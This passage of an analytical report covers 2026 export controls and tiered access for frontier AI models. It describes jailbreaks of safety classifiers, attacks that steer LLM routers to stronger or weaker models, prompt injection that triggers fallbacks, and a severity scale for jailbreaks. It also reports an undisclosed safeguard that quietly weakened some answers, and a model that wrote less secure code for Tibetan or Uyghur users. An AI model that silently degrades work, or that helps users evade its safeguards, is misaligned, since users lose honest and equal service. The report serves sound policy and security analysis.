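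Officials also objected to how Anthropic behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A senior official spoke of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

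Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed nothing special, because less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

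If those tests are right, the order did not keep this particular ability from China, since a Chinese model already had it. The government could fairly answer that it was worried about the hacking skills Fable shares with Mythos 5. Someone who had found a small hole in Fable's safeguards might go on to find a large one and gain access to those skills. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

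That is a reason to test the safeguards urgently, but a weaker reason for a worldwide ban, because nobody had shown that the hole could be widened. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original and the improved safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### Is using a model an export?

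The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department regularly sends these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. This order was much broader than any earlier letter.

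Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. That provision is an odd basis for an order that also applied to Canadians, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

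Even if the models are controlled technology, letting someone use them may not count as exporting them, because a person using Fable 5 receives answers but not the weights. The two kinds of export under American rules that could matter here are sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, which is known as a deemed export.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is hard to call a release. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Similarly, the rules for ordinary software exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

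The government might argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing it because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The argument has some merit, but it applies to any model worth copying, and the order covered only two models.

One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The question barely came up with 1990s encryption software, because foreign customers received a copy of the program.

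### How the ban ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also send more harmless coding and debugging requests to the fallback model.

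It also made four commitments to the government:

- Government evaluators get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff work with them during the tests.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its reports on threats before publishing them.
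- It provides dedicated teams and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It works with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

None of these requires a separate version for foreigners. The new classifier applied to every user of Fable 5, so an order directed at foreigners also left Americans with a slightly more restricted product. Some software companies did much the same in the 1990s by selling everyone the export version.

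Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its four proposed criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools (including weaker models) already allow, the range of attacks it helps with, the effort needed to use it and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale would give officials and companies a definite basis for debating how serious a jailbreak is, which they lacked on 12 June.

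Critics were glad the ban had ended but unimpressed by how the government had handled it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said it illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were off, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

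OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the series to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. There were no published criteria and no appeal. The limit applied to all three models in the series, including Luna, the cheapest, although the worry was presumably about Sol, the most capable. OpenAI's other customers could use only its earlier models.

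In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of screening should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, after 13 days of screening.

Officials disagreed about whether the government had approved anything. When the launch date became known, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (*Scoop*, 2026). The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI may have had a legal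 right to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market.

### What the companies check and what they unlock

The companies' own tiers have no end date. Anthropic has kept its two versions through several updates, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has had two levels of vetted access, Blue and Red, since August. The table gives the November terms for Claude and the August terms for OpenAI.

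| Version | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | The full model behind strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants working in cybersecurity or biomedical research | The same model with looser safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | The model with filters on cybersecurity requests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | The same model without those filters |
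| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved specialists in advanced security research | A version trained further for cybersecurity, which refuses much less |

Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that individuals could also apply when the previous version came out. The offer is much wider than in April, when only 12 chosen companies had a Mythos model.

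Under the programme described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), applicants verify their identity and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. OpenAI then monitors what they do, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. OpenAI intends the access for defensive work on systems the user owns or has permission to test.

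Blue and Red differ more than their names suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse them. Blue mainly helps with more routine work that the filters used to block by mistake.

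Red reduces refusals more than it adds skill. In one test, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse in another that involved finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks it did worse because its reports were sometimes too short. Members of the public using Sol therefore have a model about as capable as the one specialists use, but it refuses their requests far more often.

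OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI first released the model only to vetted Daybreak members, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. After users complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon.

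The two companies say they check who applicants to these programmes are and what work they do. They don't list nationality as a criterion, though people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve can't get Fable either. A security specialist in Seoul may therefore qualify for a version that most people in California can't use.

### China's draft and the American chip rule

China proposed its own export restrictions in October 2026, in a draft known as Announcement No. 48. The draft would cover top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models), advanced AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). It would set clearer limits on the technology that Chinese AI companies could take with them when expanding abroad.

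This is still a proposal, but it could matter a good deal because Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. If the final rules barred them from publishing their strongest weights, they might release older or smaller models to the world and keep the best ones at home. This would be more like an export edition than anything the United States did in 2026, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

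The US Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November, restricts access to chips. It requires a supplier to have a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import the chips might rent time on them in another country.

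Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-law measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Officials think buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil might pass advanced chips on, so the rule also requires licences for sending them there, with an exception for American companies.

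The rule limits computing power, which may leave Chinese companies with weaker models of their own. But it doesn't limit how capable a model AI companies may offer to foreigners. It also removed the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing scheme, which the government never enforced. Without that category, officials who want to restrict a particular model will probably have to rely on individual letters like the one Anthropic received.

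### Does any government require a weaker model for foreigners?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to require companies to make a less capable model for foreigners and keep supplying it, the way the 40-bit rule in effect did for encryption. The restrictions on models so far have instead been a temporary ban, a short period of customer screening and the companies' own policies.

The June ban is the closest legal parallel to the encryption export rules. It came from the same Commerce Department bureau, since renamed, that relaxed those rules in 2000, and it singled out people by nationality. But a software maker in 1992 knew that a program with 40-bit keys could pass review, while Anthropic had no list of changes that would have satisfied the government. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), pointed out that the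 order was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

For a short time after the ban, the situation was closer to having two editions. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, approved US organisations already had Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A foreign bank in Glasswing could therefore use only the public version, but an American one might have both. Even then, nearly all Americans could use only the public version too.

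The screening for GPT-5.6 looks more like the individual export licences that came before the 40-bit rule. Officials could screen 20 companies individually, but not the hundreds of millions of people who use these models, which is perhaps why the screening lasted less than two weeks.

The permanent company tiers resemble Server Gated Cryptography, the 1997 arrangement for banks, except that the government decided which kinds of institution qualified for that arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who qualifies for their tiers, and they can change the terms at any time.

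However, the line between company and government policy isn't always clear. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". A company that wants to avoid a repeat of June has a strong reason to add whatever safeguards it thinks officials will accept, and to decide for itself which customers might alarm them. Foreign users could then get a weaker version that no law requires, with no published rule to challenge.

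## Whether users can be moved between the stronger and weaker AI version

The export-grade cipher suites were dangerous mainly because an attacker could force people to use them even when both sides supported stronger encryption. AI services also switch people between models, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. An outsider might exploit this to move someone to a weaker model than they are entitled to. Restricted users might also reach the stronger model by defeating the safeguards that control access to it.

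### What happens when Fable 5 blocks a request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how conversations with Fable 5 and 5.1 switch models. When a classifier flags a request, Claude reruns it on a less capable Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may cause another block because the flagged request remains in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

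Cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8, while biology requests now fall back to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable than Fable in biology. Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for the riskier hacking requests, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Developers who build products on Fable have to ask for the fallback to Opus in every request, or a block produces a refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, that if the block comes partway through an answer, Opus continues from what Fable has already written. If several AI agents share a job, only the blocked agent switches to Opus.

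### Why the safeguards block harmless requests

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to err towards blocking. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

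The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless band. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers did this in June, when they got Fable to do routine defensive work that the classifier was meant to block as a precaution. Looking for a flaw to fix it is much like ordinary debugging, which is presumably why the classifier Anthropic trained in response flags more harmless coding requests.

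If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in every 100,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The same problem affects any filter that looks for something rare.

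A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that legitimate prompts triggered Fable's safeguards much more often than the 5% false-positive rate Anthropic had reported. Common triggers included CVEs, the catalogue numbers of publicly known software flaws. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic's figure of under 5% was the share of all sessions, most of them unrelated to security, that had any fallback. The complaint is still plausible, because Anthropic tells people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates and doesn't include cybersecurity among the subjects for which it reports its lowest false-positive rates.

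### Systems that choose a model automatically

Fable switches models for safety, but many AI services do it to save money. A program called a router estimates how hard each question is, then sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could manipulate that choice.

The routers they studied score each question and send it to the stronger model if the score is high enough. The researchers set the threshold so that about half the questions would go to the stronger model, then looked for short pieces of text that would raise any question's score. On four open-source routers and three sets of test questions, adding such text moved between 73% and 100% of the questions meant for the weaker model to the stronger one. The added text generally did not make the answers worse.

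The same text worked to varying degrees on commercial routers whose design the team didn't know. On Unify, it moved 79% to 91% of the questions and raised the cost of answering the whole set by a factor of about 1.7. On NotDiamond, it moved only 15% to 21% in the main test.

An attacker could use this to get better answers than they had paid for, or to increase someone else's bill. The team also tried getting questions sent to the weaker model, which is closer to a downgrade attack. The results ranged from 1% to 80%, depending on the router and the questions, even though the researchers knew exactly how each router worked.

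Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, also found that it was harder to force routers to choose the weaker model than the stronger one. They think this is partly because any added text makes a question look more complicated. But on one router where it did work, the share of school maths problems answered correctly fell from 38% to 15%.

Shafran and colleagues considered several defences:

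- **Rejecting unnatural text.** For one router, this caught 97% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When the team made the added text look more natural, the same filter caught none.
- **Having another AI model check or rephrase each question.** This would probably cost too much, since the point of a router is to save money.
- **Watching for customers whose questions go to the expensive model unusually often.** An attacker could get round this by opening new accounts.

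Zhang and colleagues proposed a filter trained on examples of altered questions. It detected over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged under 2.5% of normal questions on average. However, Shafran and colleagues' first filter also did well until attackers adapted to it.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and routers that judge difficulty. Because Fable's classifiers judge danger instead, the percentages are weak evidence of how easily someone could manipulate them. There is little other research, and *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) still described the security of systems that combine several models as largely underexplored.

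### Could an outsider force someone onto the weaker model?

An outsider would normally have to get inside an encrypted connection to change what another person types, and TLS is designed to prevent that. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with that access when they discuss forcing other people's questions to a weaker model. But Anthropic's classifiers also check everything else Fable reads, including web pages, files and material from connected services, and Anthropic warns that content the user didn't type can cause a block. An outsider who controls some of that content may therefore be able to influence which model answers.

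A user could easily be moved to the weaker model by accident. Security staff often need to examine malicious software or suspicious emails, which contain the kind of material the classifiers screen for. An attacker's file could therefore switch the defender to a weaker model for the rest of the conversation, even if the attacker didn't know Fable existed.

Switching a user to the weaker model would usually do less harm than a downgrade attack on encryption. FREAK let an attacker read the victim's messages, whereas a switch to Opus 4.8 doesn't by itself give an outsider access to anything. Opus 4.8 might miss a flaw that Fable would have found, but the user is told that the model has changed. The danger would be greater if the weaker model were also easier to manipulate through prompt injection, because an attacker could then cause the switch and exploit the weaker model.

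In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, some requests to GPT-5.6 wait for an additional safety check, and the user can choose to retry with the less capable Luna model. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user. Developers who use OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models through the API, which connects the models to other companies' software, get an error if a request is flagged, not an answer from another model.

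However, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an organisation hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity. One malicious customer could therefore cut off everyone else who uses the same company's product.

There seems to be no public case of an outsider deliberately forcing another person onto a weaker AI model. In the closest case, described in a news report cited by Zhang and colleagues, attackers steered the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 towards a faster, less secure model, which then answered a harmful request. The attackers wanted the answer for themselves, so this was a jailbreak and not an attack on another user.

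The case shows that a weaker model isn't automatically a safe fallback. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the weaker model gave harmful answers to 76% of the harmful requests, compared with about 10% for the stronger one. A safe fallback has to refuse such requests reliably or be unable to fulfil them.

### Does the user know which model answered?

In FREAK and Logjam, an outsider deceived both the browser and the server, and neither could see what the other had received. With Fable, one company runs the strong model, the weaker model and the classifiers that choose between them, so it can record every switch and tell the user. If a classifier is easy to manipulate, the company can replace it for everyone at once, without waiting for millions of server operators to act.

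But the company has to decide to tell users, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic at first failed to. In February, a user of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The program's logs showed that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, quotes the company as saying that its cybersecurity checks were rerouting users and that it planned to add notifications. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still advised users who suspected a mistake to check which model had answered.

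Anthropic's failure was more deliberate. It launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that made some answers about building advanced AI less effective, and it did not tell users when this happened. It disclosed the safeguard only in the model's system card, a long technical document. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After an outcry, the company apologised within two days of the launch and said that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the change in its changelog.

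*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust, which takes time". Anthropic could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives.

Every notice tells an attacker that the classifier has caught them, which helps them look for a way around it. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. But an invisible safeguard leaves honest users relying on something weaker than they think, much as the owners of TEA1 radios did.

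Even when a provider announces a switch, the notice may not reach the person using the product. If a company builds a product on Fable, Anthropic reports the switch to that company's software, and the company decides what to tell its customers. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that some switches produce no event in the data stream they receive. The usage record that comes with each answer always shows which model produced it, but developers have to check that record.

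Users also have to trust the provider's records. In TLS 1.3, the browser can check the server's signature on the messages the two exchanged, including the choice of cipher suite. An AI user has no comparable way to confirm which model wrote an answer. Even the logs that revealed the Codex switch only recorded what OpenAI's servers had sent to the program.

### When both tiers use the same model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are again "two configurations" of one model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them. So only the safeguards prevent Fable users from using Mythos's abilities.

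Anthropic's launch tests suggest the safeguards are hard to get past. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. An outside partner also sent Fable harmful cybersecurity requests, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. These were single requests, though, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Anthropic said it had not seen a successful jailbreak on complex, realistic hacking tasks, which suggests that some had worked on simpler ones.

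Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even for business customers, partly to find attacks that are visible only across many requests. Nobody could monitor for attacks on export-grade encryption in this way, because an attacker could record a connection and break the key on their own computer.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one dangerous thing, which limits its value to an attacker. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, such as many kinds of hacking. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

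A universal jailbreak would be like the Logjam team's attack on a shared prime. Finding it would take a lot of work, but the attacker could then reuse it with little effort. Unlike that attack, the jailbreak would stop working once the provider noticed it and updated the classifiers.

The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting would score jailbreaks as follows.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
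|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for several targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

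The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a jailbreak that is easy to find and use but unlocks little is urgent or trivial.

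A jailbreak's score will also change with time. Once somebody publishes it, more people can find it. But its capability gain shrinks as other models catch up. A Fable jailbreak that would be alarming today might give attackers little extra help once they can use an open-weight model with the same skills. Export-grade encryption, by contrast, became more dangerous with age, because the keys became easier to break while the messages still needed protecting.

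### Can a provider leave the dangerous ability out?

Jailbreaks would matter much less if the public model lacked the dangerous ability altogether. A developer can try to remove the ability from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, or filter the relevant material out of the training data.

Unlearning has a poor record at removing knowledge from models. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other lost facts. This suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo the leading unlearning methods.

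Filtering the training data works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data without material that could help someone make biological weapons. The models largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, and a much larger model might be better at filling the gaps.

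To restore removed abilities by retraining a model, users need its weights or a service that lets them adjust it, so this is mainly a problem for open-weight models. Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it, though they may be able to give it the missing information.

Skills are probably harder to filter out than facts. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. A developer can remove documents about a subject, but a capable model may still work out answers about it from general knowledge.

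The problem is worse in cybersecurity, because finding flaws in software depends on understanding how software works. A model that couldn't find those flaws would probably be a worse programmer too. A company that wants to sell the public a first-rate coding model may therefore have little choice but to leave the hacking ability in and rely on safeguards to block its use.

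## Whether weaker models leave their users less secure

A provider that doesn't want to rely on filters can give restricted users a less capable model, either smaller or older. But such a model may also protect its users less well.

A weaker model could leave its users less secure if it is easier for attackers to manipulate, writes code with more security holes, or behaves worse when it works on its own. Some models do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a single safety score would be misleading.

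### Resisting prompt injection and jailbreaks

OpenAI already has something like a weaker tier, based on price. Since 7 October 2026, paying ChatGPT customers have had GPT-6 Sol, while people on the free and Go plans get the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The two models make a good comparison because they are about the same age. OpenAI trained both with methods similar to those for its top model, GPT-6 Astra, according to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. Luna is clearly less capable, at least at hacking, scoring 45% on the ExploitBench test against 83% for Sol.

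鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives OpenAI's results for this pair. The testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives independent figures for a second pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol, both dated 17 November.

| Test | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its instructions when other text conflicts with them | GPT-6 Sol, 99.99% | GPT-6 Luna, 99.79% |
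| Resists prompt injection hidden in material it reads | GPT-6 Sol, 97.13% | GPT-6 Luna, 95.80% |
| Gives in to one jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.3% |
| Gives in to one jailbreak attempt about biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 3.3% |

The weaker model does slightly worse in every row. Only the first two rows directly concern the user's own security. The other two measure how easily someone can misuse the model, which mainly endangers other people.

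Small differences in resistance add up when an AI reads hostile material all day. If the prompt injection scores are the share of attacks each model resists, and each attack is independent, ten attacks would have a 25% chance of fooling Sol at least once and a 35% chance of fooling Luna. After 50 attacks, the chances would be 77% and 88%. OpenAI used an automated system to develop strong attacks for this test, so everyday ones would probably succeed less often. Luna's users are somewhat less secure, but neither group can safely rely on the model alone.

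A model's age seems to matter more than its size. Luna resisted jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation better than GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous series, however many attempts the attacker had. People using ChatGPT for free in October were therefore better protected against these attacks than anyone using GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer. Giving restricted users a small current model might reduce their security only a little, but leaving them with an old one, as Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 does, could reduce it more.

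Someone who lost access to a leading model and chose a poor substitute from another company could lose far more protection than someone who moved from Sol to Luna. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in late November, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. Nemotron also did badly on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. Judging from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), attackers given 15 attempts seem to have succeeded against it 94.3% of the time. Google's newest Gemini models, however, were among the strongest on the same test.

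These scores also depend on how good the attackers are. In a contest in spring 2025, participants attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). Every model failed at least some of the time, The Decoder reported. Later, the security company PromptArmor described its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Carbon's perfect record elsewhere was partly due to weaker attacks.

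### Flaws in the code that models write

The evidence is mixed on whether less capable models write less secure code. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models chose the insecure solution 45% of the time. Larger models did not do significantly better than smaller ones, and newer models wrote code that worked more often but was no more secure.

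The American security company CrowdStrike found more improvement over time in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), where newer models wrote more secure code than older ones, even when the newer models were smaller. A model with 120 billion weights did better than DeepSeek-R1, an older model with 671 billion. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also did better on average than other models of the same size.

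Veracode's result covers many more models than the handful for which CrowdStrike published this comparison. The two companies measured security differently, and neither tested models from 2026. But both results are evidence against the idea that smaller models necessarily write less secure code. If CrowdStrike is right about the effect of a model's age, restricted users would again get more secure code from a small new model than from a large old one.

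Most controlled experiments have compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who had none. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller effect: students with an assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. Both studies used models that are now very old. The overconfidence may matter more than the error rates, because a programmer who can't spot insecure code won't notice that a weaker model is writing more of it.

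### Worse code for politically sensitive groups

CrowdStrike mainly wanted to find out whether a model writes worse code when the prompt mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They ran the weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

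The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who or what the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. None of the descriptions was relevant to the task. Each model answered every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A separate AI model graded the code, and a human check of 85 answers found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

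DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description and 27.2% of the time for the Tibetan control system, a 43% increase. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had even stronger biases.

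The Tibetan figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced only 250 answers, so the rates for two descriptions could easily differ by several percentage points by chance, and CrowdStrike picked this example from 121. The same effect across several sensitive groups is more convincing. The grader could also have been biased against code that mentioned one of those groups.

CrowdStrike did not know why the code got worse, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese content rules had taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this also affected its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training emergent misalignment. The training data may also have contained worse code connected with these places and groups, or an odd political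 detail may simply have distracted the model. An experiment that changes only the prompt can't distinguish between these explanations.

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident that caused indirect harm. That seems premature, because CrowdStrike's evidence comes from tests, not from software that a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation used.

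The study still matters for mandated tiers. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, training a model to treat certain people or subjects differently may also make it worse at unrelated work, without the company intending or noticing it. If a government required weaker answers about hacking, for instance, restricted users might also get less secure payment forms. Filters outside the model don't carry this risk because they don't change its weights. However, CrowdStrike's result comes from one family of models, and political training may have different side effects from training that limits an ability.

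### Cheating and ignoring limits

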